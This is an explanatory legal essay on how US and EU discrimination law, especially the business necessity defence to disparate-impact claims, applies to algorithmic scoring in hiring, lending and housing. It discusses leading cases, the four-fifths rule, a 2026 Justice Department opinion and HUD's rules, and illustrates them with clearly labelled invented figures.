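# Business necessity as a defence of algorithmic scoring in US and EU discrimination law

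## How a discrimination claim against a scoring system is argued

Business necessity is a defence to claims of disparate impact in US discrimination law. Disparate impact occurs when an employer, lender or landlord applies one rule to everybody but turns away one racial group, or one sex, far more often than another. It can be unlawful even if nobody intended it. The defendant may answer that the rule serves a business need sufficient to justify the effect. The first disputes over this defence concerned diplomas and written tests, but they increasingly concern scores that statistical models assign to job applicants, borrowers and tenants.

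### From features to a decision

A scoring system uses a formula to combine facts about a person, such as income or years of credit history, into one number, the score. These facts are called features. The lender or employer picks a threshold, and only people who score at or above it get the loan or the interview.

Usually a program goes through past cases, such as old loans with a record of who repaid, and looks for the formula that best predicts a chosen outcome. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) calls this program the "trainer" and the resulting formula, which scores each new applicant, the "screener". People still choose the outcome, the past cases and the features.

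A scoring formula that uses neither race nor sex can still produce different acceptance rates between groups. Suppose a lender gives every applicant 500 points, adds 10 for each year of credit history and 1 for each $1,000 of income, and accepts anyone who scores at least 650. An applicant with an income of $60,000 and twelve years of history scores 680 and gets the loan, while one with the same income and four years of history scores 600 and does not. If members of one group tend to open their first accounts later in life, more of them will score below 650, and the group will have a lower selection rate (the share of its applicants whom the lender accepts).

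The gap alone does not show whether credit history is a good guide to repayment in that formula. Kleinberg and colleagues list several possible sources of a disparity. The builders may have picked an outcome that already disadvantages one group, as when they use past arrests to stand for past crime. They may have supplied features that describe one group poorly, or the training may have gone wrong. Even if none of this happened, the groups may differ on average in the outcome itself, for instance because one of them had worse schools.

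Kleinberg and colleagues think these causes are easier to separate in a formula than in a manager's judgment, since an investigator can change one feature and see the effect on the score. That seems right, but their argument depends on the system's user having kept the training data and a record of design choices, and on the investigator getting access to both, which a rejected applicant normally doesn't have.

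### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law also has an older kind of claim, disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. A lender would commit disparate treatment by deducting 20 points from every woman's score, or by choosing a feature because it screened women out. The claimant has to prove intent but can use indirect evidence.

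A disparate impact claim does not require proof of discriminatory intent. Tobia's *Disparate Statistics* traces the theory to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The power company required workers to have a high-school diploma or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also covered practices "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

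The prohibitions on disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. A lender that noticed a gap and set a lower threshold for the worse-off group would face the same problem.

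Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of college applicants whose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. Only a model that has race as a feature can learn that those students go on to do better than their letters suggest, and correct for it. A model without that feature preserves the teachers' bias, but adding it invites a disparate-treatment claim. Kleinberg and colleagues say the legal result in that situation is not entirely clear.

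### The three steps

Courts worked out the order of argument under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work. The Supreme Court outlined it in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Disparate-impact claims under the separate lending and housing statutes, where available, follow much the same order.

The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. This showing, called a prima facie case, obliges the defendant to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Lawyers' readings of that phrase range from close to indispensable to merely helpful. If the defendant fails to meet this standard, the claimant wins. Otherwise, the claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, meaning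 another practice that would meet the same need with a smaller disparity, if the defendant refuses to adopt it.

EU courts first ask a similar question, whether an apparently neutral criterion puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage (indirect discrimination). If it does, the scoring system's user must offer an objective justification by showing that the criterion pursues a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means.

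A US claimant must usually identify the "particular practice" that caused a disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the claimants pointed out that an Alaskan salmon cannery employed mostly nonwhite workers on the canning line and mostly white workers elsewhere. The Supreme Court said that this contrast was not enough, and that claimants must isolate the specific practice that produced it. In a scoring system, that practice could be the whole decision, the threshold, or one feature such as credit history. Congress made an exception for decision processes whose parts cannot be separated, and some states have copied it. The Texas version, which appears in FindLaw's *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases*, lets a claimant attack the process as one practice after convincing the court that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". A formula with several hundred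 interacting features seems to fit the exception, but less so if the defendant can quickly rerun the model without any given feature. Either side may well raise that argument when it helps.

Since June 2026 the federal executive has taken a much narrower view of disparate-impact liability. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, that its approach was unconstitutional. The Office reasons that nearly every hiring criterion disadvantages some protected group, so liability for effects alone pushes employers to hire by race to avoid being sued. It treats disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. At the first step of a claim, it would require the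 claimant to allege, from the start of the suit, facts showing that the practice itself caused the disparity, rather than something else in the employer's process or outside it. This would be hard for an applicant who has seen only a rejection email.

Former agency leaders have objected that this opinion rests heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia in *Ricci* that no other justice joined, according to *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, an account of their response by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The opinion governs what federal agencies do, but it does not bind courts or amend Title VII, and private claimants can still sue.

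### A lender, with invented figures

An example with invented figures makes the measures easier to compare. A lender scores 10,000 applicants, 7,000 from group A and 3,000 from group B, using the same formula and threshold for everyone.

| | Applicants | Accepted | Rejected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 7,000 | 4,200 | 2,800 | 60% |
| Group B | 3,000 | 1,260 | 1,740 | 42% |
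| Total | 10,000 | 5,460 | 4,540 | 54.6% |

Of the 5,460 borrowers, 273 (5.0%) default. The example assumes for now that we know whether every applicant would repay, including those the lender turned down. Real lenders don't know this, because they see repayments only from the people they accept.

### Measuring the disparity

The simplest measure is the impact ratio, which is the selection rate of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. Here it is 0.42 divided by 0.60, or 0.70, so an applicant from B is 70% as likely to be accepted as one from A.

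People who build and audit scoring systems often compare this number with 0.80. The threshold comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies issued together to settle their disagreements about pre-employment tests. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths as such evidence (EEOC, 1978). The lender falls below this threshold. To reach it, Group B would need a selection rate of 48%, or 1,440 loans, which is 180 more than it got.

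In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2026) stress that the four-fifths threshold was never a rule of law. The agencies offered it as a rule of thumb for deciding where to spend their enforcement effort, and said it was not meant for resolving individual complaints. It became prominent because the agencies asked for validation, the evidence that a test predicts or measures what the employer uses it to judge, only if the test had an adverse impact. Validation was expensive, so employers had a strong incentive to stay above 0.80.

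The Guidelines allow exceptions to the figure in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small, or if a recruitment drive has brought in an unusual pool of candidates. If an employer keeps no records and employs fewer of a group than the labour market would suggest, the agencies may infer an adverse impact from the missing records.

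Raghavan and Kim illustrate the problem with small numbers by comparing two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, so that the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.67 at both. The first firm had 100 applicants of each sex. The second had 10 of each, so it hired three men and two women. Had it hired one more woman and one fewer man, the ratio would have shown a disparity against men. Courts therefore tend to ask about statistical significance, which is how likely chance alone would be to produce a gap at least this large if the practice made no difference between the groups. They use tests such as the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test, with a conventional cut-off of 10%, 5% or 1%. Even for the larger firm, a simple test gives a probability of about 10%, which is above the usual 5% cut-off.

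If the hypothetical lender had 10,000 applicants and there were no real difference between the groups, chance would typically separate the two selection rates by about one percentage point. The lender's gap is 18 points, more than sixteen times that, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

With many applicants, even a small gap can be statistically significant. Suppose the lender had accepted 57% of group B instead of 42%. The impact ratio would be 0.95, well above four-fifths, yet a three-point gap among this many applicants would arise by chance only about once in two hundred times. Appeal courts disagree about whether such a gap is enough for a prima facie case. Tobia contrasts *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), where a one-point difference was enough, with an earlier Texas decision that dismissed 4.5 points as trivial. He counts three federal circuits against requiring a gap of some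 practical size and six in favour, but suspects the split is narrower because judges use "practical significance" both for the size of an effect and for their confidence that it exists. He argues that defendants should have to justify any real disparity, however small, and that size should matter only when the court weighs the justification. If he is right, almost any lender or employer with enough applicants will have to defend its scoring at the second step, and the business necessity defence will mostly determine which systems are lawful.

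The impact ratio also depends on whether it compares acceptances or rejections. A lender that accepts 96% of group A and 88% of group B has an impact ratio of 0.92, well above four-fifths, but it rejects people from B three times as often. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) points out that the two ratios differ and that the arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either. The paper also reports that popular fairness software had turned the agencies' rule of thumb into a metric called "disparate impact". A common definition of this metric compares a minority with the majority, whereas the Guidelines compare each group with the one that has the highest selection rate. A developer can therefore infer little about how a lawsuit would go from a toolkit that reports no disparate impact.

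The comparison also depends on which people are counted. The lender's table covers those who applied. If its advertising put off people from group B with weak credit histories, the group B applicants would be stronger than average for their group, and the table would understate the effect. Watkins and colleagues give the example of firefighters serving Brooklyn, whom a claimant might compare with the population of Brooklyn or of all New York City. Some claims have failed because the claimant chose too broad a population.

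An employer whose résumé score screens out one group cannot defend the score by showing that it corrected the imbalance at interview. The Supreme Court rejected this "bottom line" defence in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Under the Guidelines, however, the agencies would usually leave the individual parts of a hiring process alone if the process as a whole had no adverse impact.

The claimant has shown a ratio of 0.70, a gap that chance cannot plausibly explain, and a single formula that produced it. This does not make the lender liable. Raghavan and Kim note that the outcome of a statistical test does not establish that discrimination occurred, but moves the burden to the defendant. The lender will reply that the score is necessary, because a lender has to tell good risks from bad and the score is the reason only 5.0% of its borrowers default. That defence raises the questions of what the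 score must be necessary for, what it should be compared with, and who has to prove it.

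## What business necessity requires under US employment law

Employers have argued for more than fifty years that a practice is necessary whatever its side effects, and most US law on business necessity comes from their cases. Title VII does not define the term, and judges have read it both strictly and loosely. Under the strictest reading, few cut-offs on a ranked list of résumés would be lawful if they produced a disparity, while nearly all would be lawful under the reading that the federal executive adopted in June 2026.

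### Griggs and Albemarle

Until 1965 the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in any department that ran the plant. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the company had required a high-school diploma for the better-paid departments since 1955. When it stopped restricting Black workers to Labor, it also required a diploma to transfer out of that department. On the day Title VII took effect, it added two aptitude tests for new hires. Existing workers without a diploma could later qualify for transfer by passing the Wonderlic test of general intelligence and the Bennett test of mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were close to the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have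 failed.

In 1960, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school, according to *The Roots of Disparate Impact*. If the plant's applicants resembled the state's men, the diploma rule had an impact ratio of about 0.35. The tests probably had a lower ratio, since in another case the EEOC had found that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates passed a set of tests that included the same two, a ratio of about 0.10.

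A company vice president testified that management expected the requirements to improve the overall quality of the workforce, but nobody had studied whether they did. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the diploma rule continued to do satisfactory work and win promotions in the departments it covered. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. Chief Justice Burger wrote that "the touchstone is business necessity", and that the employer must show that a requirement has a "manifest relationship to the employment in question". Tests had to measure "the person for the job and not the person in the abstract".

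Lawyers on both sides have quoted Griggs ever since, because Burger did not settle on one formula. "Necessity" suggests that the business could not manage without the practice, while "a reasonable measure of job performance", also in the opinion, suggests a much lower standard. Burger was clearer that the employer had to bring evidence, and that a manager's belief in the requirement did not count.

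In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill used general-ability tests to fill its skilled jobs. Four months before trial, it hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study comparing current workers' test scores with their supervisors' rankings of them. The Supreme Court found the study "materially defective". Scores correlated with rankings in some groups of jobs but not in others. The supervisors had ranked people without stated criteria, so nobody could tell what the rankings measured. Most of the workers studied were near the top of their job ladders, although the mill used the tests to pick people for jobs at the bottom. The workers studied were also experienced and white, whereas many applicants were inexperienced and not white.

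An employer that trains a résumé model on its current employees' performance reviews repeats much of this study's design. The model predicts supervisors' opinions, and its training data covers only people who already passed an earlier selection. A larger dataset fixes the patchy correlations but not the other defects.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody*, the Supreme Court also explained why a claimant may respond to a job-related test by pointing to an alternative. If another device would also serve the employer's legitimate interest "without a similarly undesirable racial effect", the Court treated that as evidence that the test was a pretext for discrimination. Both sides still argue over the word "pretext" because it seems to make intent relevant to a claim that does not require it.

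### Who has to prove necessity

Over the next few years the Court applied the standard strictly in one case and loosely in another. *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) concerned Alabama's requirement that prison guards be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which ruled out about 41% of women and under 1% of men. The state said it needed strong guards, but it had no evidence tying height and weight to strength, and it could have tested strength directly. The Court wrote in a footnote that a discriminatory practice must be "necessary to safe and efficient job performance". Two years later, in *New York City Transit Authority v. Beazer*, it accepted the authority's refusal to hire anyone on methadone, even for jobs that posed no danger. The Court thought it was enough that the rule significantly served the authority's goals of safety and efficiency, even if those goals did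 not require it. This was a second reason for the result, because the Court had already ruled against the claimants on their weak statistics.

Clara Watson, a Black bank employee in Texas, applied for four promotions, and each time her white supervisors chose a white candidate without using formal criteria. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that claimants can bring disparate-impact claims against subjective judgments as well as tests. An employer therefore gains little protection from these claims by having a recruiter look at each score and then use her own judgment.

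Four of the justices feared that this holding would push employers to adopt quotas, because claimants could use statistics to challenge any discretionary decision. Justice O'Connor, writing for the plurality, proposed to limit that risk by giving the employer only the burden of production, meaning that it would have to present some evidence of a legitimate business reason. The claimant would keep the burden of persuasion throughout, and so would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced. O'Connor also wrote that employers need not always produce formal validation studies, and that the cost of an alternative counts in deciding whether it is as effective as the employer's own method.

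A year later, in *Wards Cove*, the salmon cannery case, five justices made most of this law. They held that a practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way" but did not have to be essential. A "mere insubstantial justification" would not be enough, because employers could use it to hide discrimination.

Congress reversed part of that decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 (42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(k)). The employer must now "demonstrate" its defence, and Title VII defines "demonstrates" as meeting the burdens of both production and persuasion. The employer therefore loses if a court cannot decide whether a résumé score predicts good work.

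Congress could not agree on how necessary a practice had to be. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush vetoed a bill that defined business necessity, calling it a quota bill. As a compromise, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 states that Congress meant to codify the concepts of "business necessity" and "job related" from Griggs and the Court's other decisions before Wards Cove. Congress barred courts from consulting any legislative history on the point except a short memorandum, which repeats that statement. The earlier decisions include both Dothard and Beazer, which differ on how necessary a practice must be, so judges still had to choose between them.

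### Strict and lenient readings

The Third Circuit, the federal appeal court whose area includes Pennsylvania, took a strict view of business necessity in *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999). SEPTA, the transit authority for the Philadelphia area, wanted fitter transit police and required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. Almost 60% of the men and 12% of the women passed, an impact ratio of about 0.2. SEPTA argued that fitter officers make more arrests. The court replied that evidence that more of a quality is better does not justify a particular cut-off. Because Congress had required business necessity as well as job-relatedness, the cut-off had to reflect the minimum qualifications needed to do the job successfully. Many serving officers had failed the test and kept their jobs, which weakened SEPTA's case.

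SEPTA nevertheless won when the case came back in 2002. Its studies now indicated that applicants who passed the run would succeed at the physical tasks of the job 70% to 90% of the time, compared with 5% to 20% for those who failed. The judges also noted that most women could pass after moderate training. So an employer can meet the minimum-qualifications test, though with difficulty, if performance drops sharply below the threshold.

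In *El v. SEPTA* (2007), the same court had to adapt the test to a rule about risk. Douglas El drove passengers with disabilities for a SEPTA contractor. The contractor dismissed him on learning that, forty years earlier, he had been convicted of second-degree murder over a gang fight when he was fifteen. SEPTA's contracts barred anyone who had ever had a violent conviction. The judges held that such a policy must accurately separate applicants who pose an unacceptable risk from those who do not. They had doubts about a lifetime ban, but SEPTA's expert testified that even old violent convictions slightly raise the chance of another. SEPTA won without a trial because El had no expert to rebut that testimony.

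Courts elsewhere have often accepted much weaker evidence. In *Spurlock v. United Airlines* (1972), the Tenth Circuit upheld United's requirement that flight officer applicants have a college degree and 500 hours of flying time. United had figures showing that applicants with more flying hours did better in its training programme, but it defended the degree requirement mainly with its officials' testimony that graduates cope better with classroom instruction. The court reasoned that the employer's burden is lighter when a job demands great skill and a bad hire could endanger lives.

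Suppose an employer receives 2,000 résumés for 50 clerical jobs and interviews the 200 applicants whom a model ranks highest. The employer has also used the model to score people it hired earlier without one. Of those who would have ranked in the top tenth, 80% were doing satisfactory work after a year, compared with 74% in the next tenth. (These figures are invented.) If the difference is too large to be chance, a judge who follows Beazer or Spurlock would probably accept the score, because higher-ranked people do better, which gives the employer a sound reason to prefer them.

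Under Lanning, the employer would struggle to justify its cutoff. Three-quarters of the applicants just below it could do the job, whereas SEPTA's running test was upheld because ability to do the job dropped much more sharply below the pass mark. The employer set the cutoff at 200 only because its recruiters have time for 200 interviews. It would reply that SEPTA ran a pass-or-fail test, whereas it has more capable applicants than jobs and must rank them. This argument has some merit, and a court could confine Lanning to pass marks. But the court would then have to explain why a disparity that is unlawful in a pass mark becomes acceptable when applicants are plentiful, since the text of Title VII does not make that distinction.

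El would bear on a model that screens out applicants as risks, for example because gaps in their employment history predict that they will leave within months. The employer would need evidence that the filter distinguishes applicants who are likely to leave early from those who are likely to stay, and that early departures cost it enough to make the risk unacceptable. If the correlation holds on average but the filter misclassifies many individuals, a claimant could challenge it, but only with evidence of the errors.

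### Refusing an alternative, and discarding a test

At the third step, the claimant must show that the employer "refuses to adopt" the alternative, which suggests that someone must first have offered it. The Seventh Circuit read the words that way in *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003), requiring claimants to show a viable alternative and give the employer an opportunity to adopt it. A rejected applicant whose expert builds a fairer résumé model two years into the lawsuit may therefore be too late to challenge the original decision. Stronger evidence would be that the employer's own analysts had built such a model and management had rejected it.

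A less discriminatory alternative can be a small change to the existing practice. Boston's police department dismissed officers whose hair tested positive for cocaine, and Black officers tested positive more often. Officers argued that the test sometimes picked up drugs from the environment. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), the First Circuit agreed with the department that the test was job-related but sent the case back, because a jury could find that following a positive hair test with random urine tests would have been as accurate and wrongly accused fewer people.

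Ricci limits how an employer can act on a disparity before anyone sues. On New Haven's exam for fire captains, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of both Black and Hispanic candidates. The impact ratio was 0.59, so the city plainly faced a prima facie case, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough to justify discarding the results. An employer needs a "strong basis in evidence" that the test is not job-related or that it has refused an equally valid alternative, which in effect means gathering the evidence that claimants would use against it.

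New Haven could not do this. The company that wrote the exams had interviewed and observed serving officers and based its questions on the department's training material. One witness suggested giving the oral part more weight than the 40% in the union contract, but nobody showed that a different weighting would be equally valid. Another proposal was to treat nearby scores as ties, but the Court said that doing so after seeing the results, to help minority candidates, would violate a separate rule in the 1991 Act against adjusting scores or using different cut-offs by race or sex.

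The Ricci majority left employers free to consider fairness while designing a test, before anyone takes it. An employer choosing a résumé model is safest if it compares the disparities of several candidate models on old data and picks one before ranking any live applicants. Scrapping a ranking after 2,000 people have received it looks much more like what New Haven did. Many employers retrain their models every few months, using one round's results to design the next, and Ricci gives little guidance on that practice.

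### The 2026 opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel went much further than Ricci in its opinion of 9 June 2026. It told the EEOC that an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful for serving a valid business purpose". In its view, background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are presumptively job-related, and only a practice with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. It supports this reading with a 2015 housing case and with Supreme Court decisions outside employment law in which "necessary" meant useful or convenient. Under this standard, the invented employer with 2,000 résumés would not need its figures of 80% and 74%, since a claimant would have to show that ranking résumés has no plausible connection to the job.

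Because the opinion requires "robust" proof of causation, an employer would also not have to trace the source of a disparity in its own selection process. The Office of Legal Counsel makes the third step harder for claimants, who must prove that an alternative would reduce the disparity and work equally well, taking into account its cost and any administrative burden. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the employer wins. A claimant who proposed a résumé model with half the disparity would lose if it were slightly less accurate or took more staff time to maintain.

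These readings rest on a constitutional argument. The equal protection guarantee forbids the government to discriminate by race, and the Office of Legal Counsel adds that the government may not push private employers to do so either. It thinks disparate-impact liability does push them, since so few hiring criteria affect all groups equally, and it draws on Heriot's *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020) for this point. The Office then applies the familiar rule that lawyers should reject a reading that would make a statute unconstitutional if a constitutional reading is fairly possible. It therefore views disparate impact as a device for detecting intent.

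The Office of Legal Counsel's main recent authority is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting rights case. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids certain discriminatory results, and courts had applied it for decades without requiring proof of intent. By the Office's account, the Supreme Court "updated" that framework so that a state is liable only where the circumstances support a "strong inference" of intentional discrimination. Challengers to an electoral map must also offer another map that meets all the state's legitimate aims just as well. The Office applies both points to Title VII, reasoning that an employer who rejects an equally good alternative probably intended the disparity, while one who rejects a costlier alternative probably just wanted to save money.

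The opinion applies to white and male claimants too. The Office of Legal Counsel relies on *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court refused to make majority-group claimants meet a higher standard in intentional discrimination cases. The Office also says that racial diversity can never be a business necessity, so an employer whose résumé score disadvantaged white applicants could not defend the score by arguing that it diversified the workforce.

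### Objections to the opinion

The presumption that common requirements are job-related is the hardest part to reconcile with the statute. Congress placed the burden of persuasion on the employer, and a presumption in the employer's favour removes much of that burden. The presumptively valid practices also include high-school diplomas and aptitude tests, the requirements that Duke Power lost over because it had no evidence for them. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that Griggs involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the segregated jobs and the date the company introduced its tests. That is a fair reading of the facts, but the Supreme Court did not rely on it. The Court left in place the lower courts' finding of no discriminatory purpose and held that good intent "does not redeem" a test unrelated to the job.

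The Office of Legal Counsel's standard is arguably more lenient than Wards Cove, which eased the employer's burden but still rejected insubstantial justifications. The Office says that Congress overrode only the part of Wards Cove about the burden of persuasion. But Congress also said that it was codifying the decisions before Wards Cove.

The Office has a better case on alternatives, although the words "equally effective" do not appear in the third step of the statute and the Office inserts them in square brackets when it quotes the text. Congress instead told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before Wards Cove. The test in Albemarle, which applied at that date, was only whether another device would "also serve" the employer's interest. The plurality in Watson had required equal effectiveness, taking cost into account, but its four votes were not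 enough to make that a holding. The majority in Ricci later referred to an "equally valid" alternative, so courts may well accept some requirement of equality. There is much less support for the rule that any reasonable doubt about cost or effectiveness defeats the claimant.

The comparison with Callais is uncertain. The Office itself says the Court was interpreting vague words in the Voting Rights Act. "Business necessity" is vague too, so a court could use the same method to narrow it. But the disparate-impact provisions clearly allocate the burden of proof, and they don't mention a "strong inference" of intent. The usual remedies also differ. A state that loses a case about its electoral map may have to draw districts with race in mind, while an employer that loses a case about a test can drop the test for everyone.

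Kim, who co-wrote the paper on the four-fifths rule with Raghavan, and the Columbia law professor Olatunde Johnson have published a reply. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they deny that Title VII demands racial proportionality and say that the Office offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also argue that Congress had the power to enact the standard and that it is fully consistent with equal protection. The lack of evidence seems the more damaging point, because the Office's constitutional argument depends on a claim about how employers behave. In New Haven, the Office's chief example, existing law already stopped the employer. But employers who quietly adjust their hiring to avoid a suit rarely end up in a reported case, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence than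 it might seem.

The opinion does not bind courts, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects employers to use the opinion's arguments in litigation (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no court appears to have adopted or rejected the opinion's reading of business necessity.

The Supreme Court may soon rule on a related question, whether a group must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination. Balingit (2026) reports in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* that the Court agreed in October to hear a suit by parents in Montgomery County, Maryland, over selective middle schools. The parents say the district designed a race-neutral policy to admit more Black and Latino children at the expense of Asian American children. Lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American children's share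 of places still exceeded their share of applicants.

That is a dispute about disparate treatment, and a ruling need not address business necessity. But Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* points to possible consequences for employment law, probably at the third step. If a neutral policy is suspect whenever it was meant to change the racial mix, an employer that switches to a less discriminatory résumé model because of the racial gap could face a claim from the applicants who did better under the old one. If it keeps the old model, it could face a claim for refusing to adopt the alternative.

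## The defence in lending, housing, age and state discrimination law

Title VII covers only jobs. The Fair Housing Act covers scores used to screen tenants or mortgage applicants, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers scores used for any kind of credit. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects workers aged 40 and over. Congress added the business necessity wording to Title VII in 1991 but not to these three statutes, so what a defendant must show depends on which statute the plaintiff sues under. Several states have their own standards. The table shows the law as of early December 2026.

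| Law | What the defendant must show | Who has to prove it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Job-related and consistent with business necessity | Employer; claimant proves any alternative | Individuals; EEOC, on the narrow 2026 reading |
| Fair Housing Act | Necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest (HUD's rule, which HUD proposes to repeal) | Defendant; claimant proves any alternative | Individuals, fair-housing groups, HUD, Justice Department |
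| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Formerly a legitimate business need; federal agencies now deny that impact claims exist | Unsettled | Individuals, if courts still allow impact claims |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | A reasonable factor other than age | Employer; no third step | Workers, applicants in some regions, EEOC |
| California employment rules | Business necessity | Employer | State Civil Rights Department, individuals |
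| New Jersey rules | Necessary for a substantial, legitimate interest | Defendant | State Division on Civil Rights, individuals |
| Illinois AI amendment | Not spelled out | Not spelled out | State Department of Human Rights, individuals |
| Colorado law, from January 2027 | No separate standard; duties of notice and review | Not applicable | State attorney general |

### Housing and the Inclusive Communities safeguards

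The leading housing case, *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), concerned tax credits that Texas gave to developers of low-income housing. Between 1999 and 2008 the state approved credits for 49.7% of proposed units in areas where fewer than a tenth of residents were white, but for only 37.4% in areas where at least nine-tenths were. A Dallas nonprofit that helped Black families rent in the suburbs argued that this pattern kept those families out of them. The Supreme Court decided by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. Justice Kennedy relied on a clause that makes it illegal to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race. He read the quoted phrase as referring to the results of an action as well as its motive.

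Kennedy then limited the claim, partly to keep landlords and planners from adopting racial quotas. As under Title VII, the claimant must trace a statistical gap to a particular policy, which the Court called a "robust causality requirement". Defendants get leeway to explain the valid interest behind a policy, and Kennedy compared this leeway to business necessity. A court can reject the explanation only if the claimant has shown an available alternative that serves the defendant's legitimate needs with less impact. When the case went back to Texas, the nonprofit lost because it had not traced the gap to a particular policy.

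Appeal courts disagree about what causation requires when a policy's unequal effect stems from an existing inequality. In 2019 the Fifth Circuit threw out a claim against Dallas-area landlords who refused tenants with federal rent vouchers, most of whom were Black, because the landlords had not caused Black families' large share of the voucher programme. A year earlier the Fourth Circuit had let Latino families sue a Virginia mobile-home park that demanded proof of legal immigration status from every adult, although the park had no influence over who lacked that status. On the Fifth Circuit's approach, a landlord with a credit-score threshold could argue that it did not cause its applicants' credit histories. If courts accept that argument, most claims about scores will fail before the landlord has to justify the threshold.

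The Virginia park did have to justify its policy, and in 2024 it failed to do so. It said it feared prosecution for harbouring people in the country illegally, but the Fourth Circuit held that ordinary renting did not create that risk.

### HUD's rule and its defences for predictive models

In 2013, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued a rule with the same three-step test as Title VII. At the second step, the defendant must prove that the practice is necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest, with evidence that is not hypothetical or speculative. HUD declined to require that a less discriminatory alternative be equally effective.

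In a February comment letter (NFHA, 2026), fair-housing groups led by the National Fair Housing Alliance argue that this rule properly codifies what the Supreme Court approved. They are right about the overall structure, but Kennedy did not say which party must persuade the court about the justification, and his "valid interest" is probably easier to show than HUD's "substantial" one.

In August 2019, during the first Trump administration, HUD proposed three defences for defendants who used an algorithm. First, a defendant could list the model's main features and show that none was a close proxy for a protected trait and that the model predicted credit risk or something similar. Checking features one at a time misses combinations of harmless-looking features that together reveal a person's race fairly well. Second, a defendant could show that it used, as intended, a model from a recognised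 outside company that set industry standards. HUD reasoned that the claimant should sue that company instead, but a company that only sells scores might argue that it had not refused anyone housing. Third, a defendant could rely on a neutral expert who had validated the model and found no close proxies among its features.

HUD dropped all three from the final rule of September 2020 and substituted a broader "outcome prediction" defence. The defendant would have to show that its policy aimed to predict an outcome, such as default, that it had a valid interest in the prediction, and that the outcome did not affect the protected group differently from similarly situated people outside it. HUD reasoned that if a lender's score was too strict on one group, the members who passed would be unusually safe borrowers and default less often than other borrowers, so a default rate as high or higher meant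 that the score was not too strict. The claimant could still defeat the defence with a less discriminatory policy that produced the same outcome without materially greater cost or burden.

The invented lender from the first section could try this argument. It accepted 4,200 people from group A and 1,260 from group B, and 273 of them defaulted. If 210 of the defaulters came from A and 63 from B, the default rate is 5.0% in both groups. The lender then has a defence on HUD's reasoning, although it accepted 60% of A's applicants and 42% of B's.

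Equal averages can hide a stricter standard, however. Suppose the borrowers divide like this:

| | Borrowers | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, score far above the threshold | 2,100 | 21 | 1% |
| Group A, score just above it | 2,100 | 189 | 9% |
| Group B, score far above the threshold | 260 | 3 | about 1% |
| Group B, score just above it | 1,000 | 60 | 6% |

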